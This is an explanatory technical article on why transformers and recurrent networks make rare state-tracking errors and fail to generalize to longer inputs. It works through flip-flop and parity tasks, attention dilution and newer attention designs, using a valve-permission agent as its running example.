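# Sporadic state-tracking errors and length-generalization failures in neural sequence models

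## What does it mean to track state, and what counts as a failure?

State tracking is the task of working out a system's current condition from the sequence of events that changed it. A chess player does this when reconstructing a board from a list of moves, and a programmer does it when working out the value of a variable after fifty lines of code. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) informally describes state-tracking problems as ones in which a text gives a series of updates to the world and the solver has to give the resulting state of the world.

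Neural networks that process sequences, including the large language models behind chatbots and software agents, learn from examples to track state. On simple systems they often learn this almost perfectly, but two kinds of error remain. A network may give the correct state on nearly every input and a wrong one on a rare input. Or it may do well at the lengths it saw in training and get worse as inputs grow longer. Researchers study both kinds of error with very small abstract machines because the correct state is always known.

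### Finite automata

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that updates its state after each input symbol. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) defines it with four parts: a finite set of input symbols $\Sigma$, a finite set of states $Q$, a starting state $q_0$, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state $\delta(q, a)$ for every state $q$ and symbol $a$. The current state is the machine's only record of past inputs, so those inputs can affect later states only through it.

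Tracking an automaton means giving its state after each input symbol. *Complex KDA* (2026) distinguishes this from recognition, which only requires determining whether the state belongs to a chosen "accepting" set. Recognition is easier because a model can confuse two accepting states and still be correct.

### A permission bit and a valve

Take an agent that operates a valve in a chemical plant. It reads a log of events. A "lock" event withdraws its permission to open the valve, an "unlock" event grants it, and everything else in the log (temperatures, pressures, messages from other machines) leaves the permission as it was. The agent must never open the valve while it is locked. An automaton with three states captures the rule, starting from Locked:

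| Current state | lock | unlock | open valve | any other event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked | Unlocked | Violation | Locked |
| Unlocked | Locked | Unlocked | Unlocked | Unlocked |
| Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation | Violation |

The bottom row makes this a safety rule in the technical sense. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, define a safety specification as one where every forbidden history has a prefix that no continuation can repair. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an automaton that recognizes exactly these "bad prefixes", so it reaches its final state exactly when the rule is broken. Outside safety work, the chess automaton in *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) also has an error state that it never leaves.

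An agent can follow some rules without tracking anything. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a water tank whose level must never fall below one liter, which the agent can check by reading the gauge. Their second example is a valve that, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. Here the agent needs to know when the valve opened as well as its current position. The permission rule also depends on the past. Suppose that one log contains "unlock" followed by twenty temperature readings, and another contains "lock" followed by the same twenty readings. The latest reading is the same in both, but the right action is different. An agent that acts on the latest reading alone has to do the same thing in both cases, so it either breaks the rule in one or misses a permitted action in the other.

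Rewards can depend on history in the same way. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that earns a reward for entering an office only if it has picked up coffee on the way. They use a finite automaton (the "reward machine") to set the reward, and point out that the agent should then choose its actions based on the automaton's state as well as the environment's. State tracking becomes necessary when the agent can work out the state only from the history. If the valve had a lamp showing whether it was locked, the agent could look at the lamp instead.

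### Flip-flop and parity

Without the violation state, only one bit remains, locked or unlocked. If lock and unlock are separate events, this is a flip-flop, an automaton that stores one bit and changes it only on a write. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) defines the flip-flop with three symbols: write 0, write 1, and do nothing. Here "lock" writes 0, "unlock" writes 1, and a temperature reading does nothing.

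Now replace the two events with a single toggle button, which unlocks the valve if it is locked and locks it if it is unlocked. There are still two states, but the machine has become parity: the valve is unlocked exactly when the number of presses so far is odd. Merrill and colleagues use the picture of a room with one light switch. The two versions run as follows, both starting from locked:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
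|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event (two buttons) | unlock | reading | lock | reading | reading |
| Bit | unlocked | unlocked | locked | locked | locked |
| Event (toggle) | press | reading | press | reading | press |
| Bit | unlocked | unlocked | locked | locked | unlocked |

If the first event is deleted from each log, nothing changes at step 5 in the two-button version, because the "lock" at step 3 had already overwritten whatever came before it. In the toggle version, the final answer flips. A flip-flop read depends only on the latest write, and the difficulty is finding that write among the other events, while a parity read depends on every press so far.

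Order, however, matters for the flip-flop, where swapping the "unlock" and the "lock" changes the final state, but not for the presses, where only the number counts. In code, the difference is between `x = 4`, which discards the old value of `x`, and `x = x + 1`, which builds on it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to sort state-tracking problems by difficulty, and places overwriting at an easier level than self-reference.

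### How a network can hold the bit

Three families of network matter here, and they would store the permission in quite different ways.

A **transformer**, the design behind most large language models, has no running memory of the bit. At each position it gathers information from earlier positions by attention, which is a weighted average:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a vector of information that the network computes at position $j$, and the weights $w_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one. The network computes each weight from how well a "query" at position $i$ matches a "key" at position $j$. To read the permission bit, it can put nearly all the weight on the most recent lock or unlock and copy the value there. Liu and colleagues note that one layer with a single attention head (one such averaging unit) can do this. But *The Expressive Capacity of State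 Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) points out that attention combines its inputs without regard to order, so finding the most recent lock or unlock requires weights that depend strongly on position. Parity is difficult for a different reason, because equal weights over $n$ events give the fraction that were presses, and the network must still work out from that fraction whether the number of presses is odd or even.

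A **classical recurrent network** updates a hidden state $h$ at each input, $h_t = \psi(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, where $\psi$ is a learned nonlinear function. This is close to an automaton, with $h$ corresponding to $q$ and $\psi$ to $\delta$. The best-known version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), adds learned gates that control how much old content stays and how much new content enters. Sarrof and colleagues cite earlier proofs that classical recurrent networks can emulate every finite automaton, even with limited numerical precision. However, they are slow to train on long sequences because each step depends on the result of the one before.

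A **linear recurrent network** drops the nonlinearity from the update so that hardware can process many steps in parallel. With a single number as the hidden state, the update is

$$h_t = a(x_t)\,h_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

where $a$ decides what happens to the old value and $b$ adds something new. Let 1 stand for unlocked and 0 for locked. Both versions of the permission bit then take a few lines:

| Event | $a$ | $b$ | Effect on $h$ |
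|---|---|---|---|
| lock | 0 | 0 | becomes 0 |
| unlock | 0 | 1 | becomes 1 |
| any other event | 1 | 0 | stays as it was |
| toggle press | −1 | 1 | becomes $1 - h$ |

The toggle row is Grazzi and colleagues' construction for parity, and it needs a negative $a$. Mamba, a widely used network of this family, keeps $a$ between 0 and 1 in its standard form, so it cannot use that row. Real models use vectors or matrices where this example has one number. Gated DeltaNet, another member of the family, holds a matrix, and at each input it erases part of what the matrix stores along one direction before writing something new there.

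*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) examines the consequences of the difference between attention and recurrence. A transformer can recompute the state from the whole log at each read, while a recurrent network can't reread the log and must update its hidden state as each event arrives. If a transformer attends to the wrong event at one read, the next read starts again from the whole log. If a recurrent network stores the wrong bit, the bit stays wrong until the next lock or unlock, or, with a toggle button, until a second mistake cancels the first.

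### Lapses, and decline with length

Training may not find weights that let a network hold the bit, even if such weights exist. It adjusts the weights on a sample of strings, and the trained network can fail in two places.

A lapse is an isolated wrong read by a model that gets nearly all other reads right, and it can happen on strings of ordinary length. Liu and colleagues found that transformers could appear perfect on fresh strings from the training distribution, yet occasionally misread the bit on strings of the same length with an unusual mix of events. The training distribution can produce such strings, but rarely does. Suppose one event in ten in the plant's log is a lock or an unlock. The chance that a given read has neither among the 100 events before it is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. A training set with a million reads would contain around 27 such reads, and a test set of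 a few thousand would probably contain none.

The other failure is one of length generalization. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) defines length generalization as the ability of a model trained on shorter sequences to maintain its performance on much longer ones. Testing for it requires separate tests at the training lengths and at longer ones. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026), for example, models are trained to follow five objects through 2 to 10 swaps. One test uses new examples from that same range, and the others use 11 to 19, 20 to 40 and 40 to 80 swaps. A model that passes the first test but fails later ones has learned the task only for short inputs, while a model that fails the first test has not learned the task.

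How far beyond its training length a model must stay accurate to count as generalizing is partly a matter of convention. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trains on strings of up to 50 symbols, tests on strings of up to 500, and counts a model as successful if its accuracy beyond 100 symbols stays near its in-distribution level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* trains on 8 to 256 variable assignments and tests on up to 64,000. On the benchmark's easier tasks, transformers with a common method of encoding position kept their accuracy up to roughly ten times the training length and then got worse. Such a model could pass the 500-symbol test but fail the 64,000-assignment one.

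The two failures may share a cause. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that transformers tend to learn a separate solution for each length within the training range, whereas recurrent networks reuse one solution across lengths. Models that reused more of their solution across lengths did better on lengths absent from training. This correlation comes from a handful of architectures tested on synthetic arithmetic and permutation tasks, but it suggests that a model can succeed within the training range without having learned a general rule.

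### Three ways to score the same model

A read is a moment when the correct output depends on the tracked state. For the agent, each time it considers opening the valve is a read. **Accuracy per read** is the share of reads the model gets right, and it can depend on which reads the test includes. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* mentions a shortcut where a model predicts the state from the final symbol alone. A model using this shortcut would score well on a permission test made up mostly of reads straight after a "lock" or an "unlock".

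**Accuracy per sequence** is the share of whole strings in which every read is right. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction for language models on long tasks, separating the accuracy of single steps from the share of runs with no mistakes. **Worst-case accuracy** is the model's score on the permitted string it handles worst. If a string counts as right only when all its reads are right, this score is 100% if the model makes no errors on any permitted string and 0% otherwise.

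Suppose a test has 10,000 logs with 100 reads each, a million reads in all, and the model gets 100 of them wrong.

| | The 100 errors fall in 100 different logs | The 100 errors all fall in one log |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy per read | 99.99% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy per sequence | 99% | 99.99% |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 0% |

The first row doesn't distinguish the two models. A recurrent network might produce the second column if it stored one wrong bit early in a log and never received another write.

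If each read succeeds independently with probability $p$, a string with $t$ reads is entirely correct with probability $p^t$. At a constant 99.99% per read, accuracy per sequence is 99% for 100 reads and about 90% for 1,000. So a drop in accuracy per sequence on longer strings shows a failure of length generalization only if accuracy per read also falls. Sinha and colleagues use this formula as a simplified baseline, and they found that real language models depart from it, with accuracy per step falling as a run goes on.

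Researchers hold models to different standards. Liu and colleagues treat any accuracy below 100% as a reasoning error, partly because a flip-flop is often one component of a larger computation, where its mistakes multiply. Izzo and colleagues prove separate bounds on the worst-case error over all possible sequences and the average error over a distribution. A finite test can disprove perfect worst-case accuracy with one counterexample, but can prove it only by covering every permitted string.

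None of the three scores measures the direction of an error. An agent that reads "locked" when the valve is unlocked waits unnecessarily, but one that reads "unlocked" when the valve is locked, and acts on it, moves the automaton into Violation. The automaton then stays there no matter how many later reads are correct.

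## Why do transformers sometimes misread a single stored bit?

Much of what researchers know about lapses comes from an artificial language that Liu and colleagues built around the flip-flop in 2023. Its strings alternate between instructions and bits, and there are three instructions. A write (w) stores the bit that follows it, an ignore (i) comes with a bit that changes nothing, and a read (r) asks for the stored bit. Take this string:

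> w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0

The read returns 0 because the only write stored a 0. The string "w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0" is illegal because the second write replaced the 0 with a 1, so the read should return 1. In the valve agent's log, "unlock" corresponds to w 1, "lock" to w 0, and a temperature reading to an ignore instruction (i).

Every string has 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions that are each followed by a bit. The first instruction is a write and the last is a read. Each instruction in between is a write with probability 0.1, a read with probability 0.1 and an ignore with probability 0.8. The bits after writes and ignores are fair coin flips. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues scored only the bits after reads, because no other bits are predictable. Networks they trained to predict every symbol, as language models do, failed in similar ways.

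This process can produce any legal string of that length, but it hardly ever produces some of them. Two further test sets make those strings common:

| Test set | Chance of an ignore | Writes in a typical string | Strings | Reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.8 | 26 | 1,000 | 26,508 |
| Sparse | 0.98 | 3 or 4 | 100,000 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 0.1 | 115 | 3,000 | 345,781 |

The plant's log is sparse on a quiet night, when the last "lock" is hundreds of entries back, and dense during a maintenance shift, when there are locks and unlocks every few seconds.

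Strings in all three sets are the same length as the training strings, so errors on them are not failures of length generalization. The 160,000 strings of a standard training run contain only about 70 reads with no write in the preceding 100 instructions. In the sparse set, more than a third of the reads with at least 100 instructions before them are of this kind.

### Errors that vary from run to run

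The standard transformer in these experiments had six layers and 19 million parameters. After training converged, it got every read in the first test set right but made errors on the other two sets. Most of its reads on those two sets were correct, and the errors came at many different distances from the preceding reads and writes.

Liu and colleagues trained this one model 500 times with different random seeds. Some runs handled the rare strings well and others did not. Both the initial weights and the order of the training strings affected the result. Error rates on the sparse strings also fluctuated between checkpoints of a single run, even while the error on ordinary strings stayed flat. An engineer who chose a checkpoint by its score on ordinary strings could therefore easily choose one that does badly on sparse strings.

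An LSTM with one layer and 133,000 parameters did far better, making no errors on either rare set in all 100 runs after a twentieth of the training steps. Larger LSTMs also extrapolated perfectly. This shows that the training strings contain enough information to learn the rule. Transformers also have enough capacity, since two layers with one attention head each are sufficient for this language. The remaining explanation is the kind of solution that training finds in an attention-based network.

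An LSTM's gates can apply the same rule whether the bit was written 5 or 500 symbols ago. Some recurrent networks learn this less reliably. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), a one-layer Mamba-2 scored 100% on ordinary flip-flop strings but 96.25% on out-of-distribution ones.

### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in search of a remedy, with at least 25 runs for each setting they compared. They varied the number of layers from 2 to 8, the width from 128 to 1,024 and the number of attention heads per layer from 2 to 16, and found no consistent relation between any of these and the error rate. Three or ten times as much training reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.

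Some changes to the training method had much larger effects. Dropout, which sets random parts of a network to zero during training, cut errors on sparse strings by about a factor of 100 when Liu and colleagues applied it to half of each input embedding. Fixed position encodings helped on dense strings but had no clear benefit on sparse ones. They also tried "attention sharpening", which adds a penalty to the training loss whenever a head spreads its weight over many positions, and this reduced errors by about a factor of ten. Their best models combined several of these methods but still misread some bits.

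Adding the rare strings to the training data reduced errors far more than any other method. Liu and colleagues trained the standard model on an equal mixture of sparse, dense and moderate strings, and found no errors in 6 of 25 runs. (The main text gives the chance of an ignore in the moderate strings as 0.9, the appendix as 0.8.)

This is encouraging because it shows ordinary training can sometimes produce a transformer that makes no mistakes in roughly 700,000 difficult reads. But after this change the sparse and dense tests come from the training distribution, so they no longer measure performance on rare inputs. The other 19 runs also each made at least one error on kinds of string they had seen many times in training. For the valve agent, the method means adding quiet nights and busy maintenance shifts to the training logs, which protects against the unusual logs that the engineers thought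 of.

### Attention dilution

Liu and colleagues found that the errors cannot be explained just by assuming that a transformer uses only the last few dozen symbols. Such a model would have to guess whenever the write lay further back, but the real models got most of those reads right. It would also read dense strings correctly, because the write is always close.

A better candidate is attention dilution. At each read, an attention head gives every earlier position $j$ a score $s_j$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

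$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

An exponential is never zero, so every position takes some of the weight, however irrelevant it is. Suppose that the right position scores $d$ higher than all the others, and that the others have equal scores. Among $T$ positions, the right one gets the weight

$$\frac{e^{d}}{e^{d} + T - 1}$$

For a lead of $d = 8$, $e^d$ is about 2,981. The other positions contribute 511 at $T = 512$ and 16,383 at $T = 16{,}384$:

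| Lead $d$ | $T = 512$ | $T = 4{,}096$ | $T = 16{,}384$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85% | 42% | 15% |
| 11.5 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Each time the input doubles in length, the lead has to grow by about 0.69 to keep the same weight on the right position. But Liu and colleagues show that if the vectors inside the network have length at most 1, every score lies between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the query and key weights can stretch a vector. The lead therefore can't exceed $2\sigma$. Since $\sigma$ doesn't change after training, the weight on the right position must eventually fall as the input gets longer.

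*On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (2025) found a related effect in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. The output of the model's first attention layer varied less from one input to another as the inputs grew longer, which is what averaging over more positions would produce.

Liu and colleagues point out that a diluted weight does not by itself cause a wrong read. Suppose a stored 1 contributes +1 to the average, a stored 0 contributes −1, and ignores contribute nothing. If the log contains one write, which stores a 1, the head outputs 0.85 at the short length and 0.15 at the long one. Both outputs are positive, and a later layer can scale up the smaller one.

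The read can go wrong when many older writes stored the opposite bit. Suppose the latest write scores 3 higher than each older write, which gives it about 20 times the weight of any one of them. The read then fails only if the older writes with the opposite bit outnumber those with the same bit by more than 20. A typical training string has 25 older writes by its end, and the chance of this is about 1 in 100,000. A typical dense string has 114, which raises the chance to about 1 in 40. A network with this flaw would almost certainly pass a test on 1,000 ordinary strings.

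Dilution fits the errors on dense strings and the decline on longer inputs. It fits the errors on sparse strings less well, because those strings are the same length as the training strings (512 symbols) and contain only slightly more irrelevant symbols.

### Choosing between several writes

To find the latest write, a head has to combine two facts about each position: whether it holds a write, and how recent it is. The solution that Liu and colleagues constructed by hand adds them together. In essence, position $j$ gets the score

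$$s_j = c\left(\text{write}_j + \frac{j}{T}\right)$$

where $\text{write}_j$ is 1 for a write and 0 for anything else. Because $j/T$ is never more than 1, no ignore can outscore a write, and the later of two writes always wins.

However, the margins between scores are small. Neighboring writes are two symbols apart, so at $T = 512$ their scores differ by only $2c/512$. The later one leads by 8 only if $c$ is 2,048. A write at the very start of the string leads the last symbol by just $c/512$.

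A trained network has to strike this balance without a formula. For example, a head might give writes a bonus of 10 and add 0.05 for each symbol of recency. Two neighboring writes then nearly tie, with scores only 0.1 apart, yet a write more than 200 symbols back scores lower than the newest ignore because the recency term has outgrown the bonus. If training raises the slope to 0.5, the later of two neighboring writes gets 2.7 times the weight of the earlier one, but a write now falls behind the newest ignore after only 20 symbols. Dense strings therefore call for a steeper slope than sparse ones. Real networks can use many heads and layers to work around this conflict, but it may explain why so many of the changes in the search helped on only one kind of string.

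Sharper attention doesn't resolve the conflict, because it multiplies every difference between scores, including any lead the wrong write has. If the wrong write scores 0.1 higher than the right one, it gets 52% of the weight they share. Multiplying that lead by 50 raises its share to 99%.

Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for a one-layer model in which the position signal grows in proportion to the position. The score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ then includes a term $a \cdot i \cdot j$, where $a$ depends on the learned weights. They show that the model can be right at every length only if $a$ is exactly zero, and the proof needs just two logs:

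- The first has one write at the start and nothing but ignores after it. If $a$ is positive, the last symbol's score eventually grows with the square of the length while the write's score grows only in proportion to the length, so the last symbol wins.
- The second has one write at the start and another just before the end. If $a$ is negative, the same squared term pushes down the recent write, and the old one wins.

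Training on short strings puts little pressure on $a$ to be exactly zero. If $a$ is one millionth, the term is only 0.25 at length 500, but at length 5,000 it is 25 and can outweigh everything else. This result covers one simple architecture, but it is consistent with a separate proof that C-RASP, a small counting language, cannot express flip-flops. The tasks that C-RASP programs can solve closely match those on which transformers generalize to longer inputs.

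Liu and colleagues also saw this in trained one-layer models. They trained one on strings of 500 inputs, half of them writes, and tested it on a string of 834 with two writes near the beginning and 800 "do nothing" inputs after them. Early in the long stretch, the head attended to the latest write. Its attention then drifted, and by the end almost all of it was on recent "do nothing" inputs. In another model, trained with the sharpening penalty, the head kept attending to an early write instead of later ones. They suspect this happens because early positions are visible from more places in each training string, but say they have no full explanation.

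### Attention that can discard events

One more recent approach changes the attention mechanism itself, replacing softmax with a function that can give a position a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of these functions called entmax, which subtract a threshold from the scores and set anything below it to zero. When one position's score is 1 higher than every other score, one member of the family gives that position all of the weight, whether there are 500 other positions or 16,000, so the additional positions don't dilute it.

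Their experiments suggest that exact zeros are only part of the answer. They trained small transformers to look up values by key in sequences of 64 symbols and then tested them on far longer ones:

| Attention function | Accuracy at 16,384 symbols | Accuracy at 65,536 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 80.2% | 3.0% |
| Entmax | 66.8% | 9.3% |
| Entmax with scores rescaled for length | 99.0% | 95.3% |

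Plain entmax did worse than softmax at the first length. Scores spread out as inputs grow, so a fixed threshold can cut off positions that matter. Giving some positions zero weight also doesn't settle which write to read, because two writes with nearly equal scores both exceed the threshold.

Threshold relative attention addresses both problems at once. Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, designed it on the view that standard attention puts content and position in conflict. It works in three steps:

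1. The head computes content scores and removes every position whose score isn't positive. In the valve agent's log, a well-trained head would keep only the locks and unlocks.
2. It counts distance among the survivors only. The latest lock or unlock is at distance 1 and the one before it at distance 2, whether five or five thousand temperature readings came in between.
3. It multiplies each survivor's weight by a learned factor between 0 and 1, once for each unit of distance. With a factor of 0.001, the latest write outweighs the previous one by a thousand to one if their content scores are equal.

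The slope no longer has to serve two purposes, because ignores don't add to the distance. Opper and colleagues compared this design with eight others on the flip-flop benchmark, using four-layer models and four seeds each. Every design scored 100% on ordinary strings. The table gives average accuracy per sequence on the rare ones for most of them:

| Design | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15% | 99.97% |
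| Learned absolute positions | 27.4% | 90.6% |
| Rotary encoding, common in language models | 100% | 72.8% |
| Differential transformer (subtracts attention noise) | 100% | 77.8% |
| Forgetting Transformer (weights decay with distance) | 100% | 93.4% |
| Contextual position encoding | 100% | 95.1% |
| Threshold relative attention | 100% | 100% |

The first and third rows are good evidence for a conflict between content and position. Without a position encoding, a model nearly always finds a distant write but can't tell which of many writes is the latest. The 0.15% looks worse than it is, because a dense string has about 115 reads and a model that got 94% of them right would still almost never get a whole string right. With rotary encoding, the model separates crowded writes perfectly but loses track of distant ones. The new mechanism combines noise removal with decay. The differential transformer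 has something close to the first and the Forgetting transformer something close to the second, but neither was enough on its own.

Opper and colleagues believe theirs is the first transformer to solve the benchmark completely. But they ran only four seeds, and if 80% of training runs gave a perfect model, four perfect runs in a row would still happen about 41% of the time. They also built a harder test that required a model to return the symbol next to either the first or the last occurrence of a trigger. They trained on sequences of up to 50 symbols and tested on sequences of 51 to 500. Threshold relative attention scored at least 99.8% for the last occurrence but between 95.6% and 99% for the first, where a preference for recent events is a handicap.

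A different line of work lets later events change how earlier ones look to the head. In *PaTH Attention* (2025), every symbol between an earlier position and the read multiplies that position's key by a matrix $I - \beta w w^\top$, where the network computes the vector $w$ and the number $\beta$ from the symbol. With $\beta = 1$ and $w$ of length 1, the matrix deletes whatever the key contained in the direction $w$. A new "lock" can thus erase the part of an old "unlock" that a read would match, while a temperature reading, with $\beta$ near 0, leaves it alone. This resembles the way Gated DeltaNet erases old content before it writes. The error rates for one-layer models were:

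| Design | Ordinary strings | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding | 6.9% | 40.3% | 0.01% |
| Stick-breaking attention (favors recent matches) | 9.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Forgetting Transformer | 8.3% | 36.3% | 0% |
| PaTH attention | 0% | 0.0001% | 0% |

The three other designs failed even on ordinary strings, so their errors came from not having learned the task, rather than from lapses. One layer was too little for them to learn it under these conditions. PaTH attention did learn the task, but it still made errors on sparse strings, at a rate of about one in a million.

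*First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026; a different Liu) presents the newest design, in which each head tracks a learned quantity along the sequence. An earlier position loses weight once that quantity drops below the position's own level. The penalty depends only on the deepest drop, so a long run of irrelevant symbols doesn't add to it. On flip-flop strings of length 256, all 15 runs of a one-layer model with this design kept their error at or below 1%, as did all 15 LSTM runs, but no run with softmax attention and rotary encoding did.

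All 15 runs of the Forgetting Transformer also passed this test, although the same design had an error rate of 8.3% on ordinary strings in the PaTH experiments. The strings in this test were half as long, and the model also used rotary encoding. Results for small flip-flop models evidently depend heavily on the set-up, so a ranking from one paper may not hold in another.

A pass mark of 1% error also allows 100 times as many errors as the 99.99% reader in the earlier examples would make. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) includes the flip-flop in a benchmark of 16 routine checks for new architectures and reports results for 24 of them. Its pass mark is even more lenient. It counts a task as solved at 90% accuracy, so a model that misread the permission bit one time in ten would pass. The test strings also have the same format as the training strings. The benchmark can therefore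 show whether an architecture learns the flip-flop at all, but it can't detect the rare errors for which the task became known.

### Do these errors explain hallucinations?

Language models sometimes contradict the text they are given or add things it doesn't contain, which researchers call closed-domain hallucination. For example, a model might summarize the plant's log and report the valve as unlocked when the latest entry is "lock". Liu and colleagues propose that language models contain internal components that work like flip-flops, and that lapses in these components cause some of these hallucinations, but they did not test this.

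*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* reports two suggestive cases. In the first, from May 2023, GPT-4 wrongly added two 16-digit numbers whose sum requires a carry to pass through many digits. The carry is a bit that the model must hold and read correctly. The second case uses flip-flop strings written as stories, in which "Alice turns the light on" is a write and "Bob eats a banana" is an ignore. Five older language models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, became less accurate as the stories grew longer.

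These cases show that language models can misread a stored bit, but they don't show that attention caused the errors. Liu and colleagues hand-picked the sums to show failures, and they acknowledge that a model can fail a prompted task for unrelated reasons, such as misinterpreting the format. A proper test would have to find the component that retrieves the fact, show that it attends to the wrong place when the model hallucinates, and show that correcting its attention corrects the answer. This proved difficult even in their small flip-flop models. Some attention heads put more weight on a wrong symbol than on the right one when the model still answered correctly, so attention weights alone are a poor guide to the cause of an error.

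The newer designs offer an indirect check because, if the hypothesis is right, a model with fewer lapses should also make fewer errors on text. The evidence so far is mixed. In language models with 760 million parameters, *PaTH Attention* raised the average RULER score at the training length from 35.7 with rotary encoding to 44.6. RULER is a set of long-context tests that includes tracking the values of variables. But Opper and colleagues found almost no difference in how well their models predicted Wikipedia text at the training length. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 30.04 with threshold relative attention and 30.11 with rotary encoding, which is within the variation between seeds.

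That second result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because perplexity averages over every word, and few words in an encyclopedia article depend on the latest of several conflicting statements. Neither experiment measured hallucinations directly. The hypothesis is most plausible for errors like the one about the valve, where the text states a fact, later changes it, and the model reports the old version. It doesn't explain false statements about the outside world, which Liu and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

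## Why do networks that learn parity fail on longer strings?

If the valve has a single toggle button, the permission bit becomes parity: the agent has to know whether the number of presses so far is odd or even. The rule takes one line of code, and recurrent networks such as the LSTM learn it easily. Transformers struggle to learn it at all, and those that succeed usually do no better than chance on longer strings. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) uses parity as a test task for this reason, calling it "mechanistically easy but practically hard". Below, a 1 stands for a press and a 0 for any other event.

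### Every press counts

The sensitivity of a yes-or-no question at a particular string is the number of single-symbol changes that would change the right answer. Averaging this over all strings of length $n$ gives the average sensitivity. For parity it is exactly $n$, the highest possible value, because changing any bit flips the answer. Other questions about a log depend on far fewer of its entries:

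| Question about the log | Average sensitivity, 100 events | Average sensitivity, 10,000 events |
|---|---|---|
| Was the first event a press? | 1 | 1 |
| Was the latest write an "unlock"? (flip-flop) | about 10 | about 10 |
| Were more than half of the events presses? (majority) | about 8 | about 80 |
| Was the number of presses odd? (parity) | 100 | 10,000 |

The flip-flop row assumes that one event in ten is a lock or an unlock, so on average nine readings follow the latest lock or unlock. Only a change to that event or to one of the readings after it can alter the permission. In a majority vote, changing a single event can change the result only when the vote is close, so the average sensitivity grows with the square root of the length.

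### One press among ten thousand

With equal attention weights over $n$ events, $k$ presses give an output of $k/n$, and one more press raises the output by $1/n$. This increase is 0.01 for a log of 100 events and 0.0001 for a log of 10,000.

In the 100-event log, 50 presses give 0.50 and the answer "even", 51 give 0.51 and "odd", and 52 give 0.52 and "even". The later layers have to reverse the answer each time the value rises by 0.01. If they code the two answers as −1 and +1, they need a zigzag function with a slope of 200. For 10,000 events, the slope has to be 20,000. A network's weights don't change after training, so a slope that is just steep enough for the shorter log is a hundred times too shallow for the longer one.

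Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved a general form of this argument. If a transformer has softmax attention, fixed weights and otherwise smooth operations, changing one symbol other than the last can change the final output by at most $C/n$, where $n$ is the string length and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights. On long strings the network must therefore give almost the same output for odd and even parity, so its loss approaches that of random guessing.

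This limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.5001 every time is always right, although its loss is nearly as high as that of random guessing. Hahn notes that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy for softmax attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

A stronger result holds for "hard" attention, where each head reads only the position with the highest score: no such transformer can compute parity at every length. The proof fixes a small share of the input bits at values that make the first layer's heads attend to them, so that each head depends on only a few of the remaining bits. Repeating this step for every layer leaves an output that depends on a bounded number of unfixed bits, however long the string is. In a long enough string, some unfixed bit therefore has no effect on the output, even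 though flipping it changes the parity.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because the softmax limit also applies to the task of deciding whether the *first* event was a press. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022), transformers trained on this task with strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000. Multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$ solved the problem completely by keeping the head's weight on the first position as strings grew. This remedy doesn't carry over to parity, because parity has no single position for the head to concentrate on.

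### Exact solutions exist

Chiang and Cholak also built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity at every length. Each position $i$ carries two extra numbers, $i/n$ and a marker for odd or even. The network works in three steps:

1. The first attention layer averages over all positions, which gives $k/n$.
2. At each position, a small feedforward network compares $k/n$ with $i/n$. It outputs $1/n$ at the position where $i = k$ and 0 everywhere else, so a log with 37 presses marks position 37.
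3. The second attention layer has one head that favors odd positions and another that favors even ones. The difference between their outputs shows whether the marked position is odd.

For even $n$, the final output is

$$s = \pm\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant and the sign gives the answer. With $c = 1$, the network assigns the right answer a probability of about 0.50004 at $n = 100$ and 0.500000004 at $n = 10{,}000$. This fits Hahn's limit, and yet the network made no errors in their tests on strings of up to 1,000 symbols.

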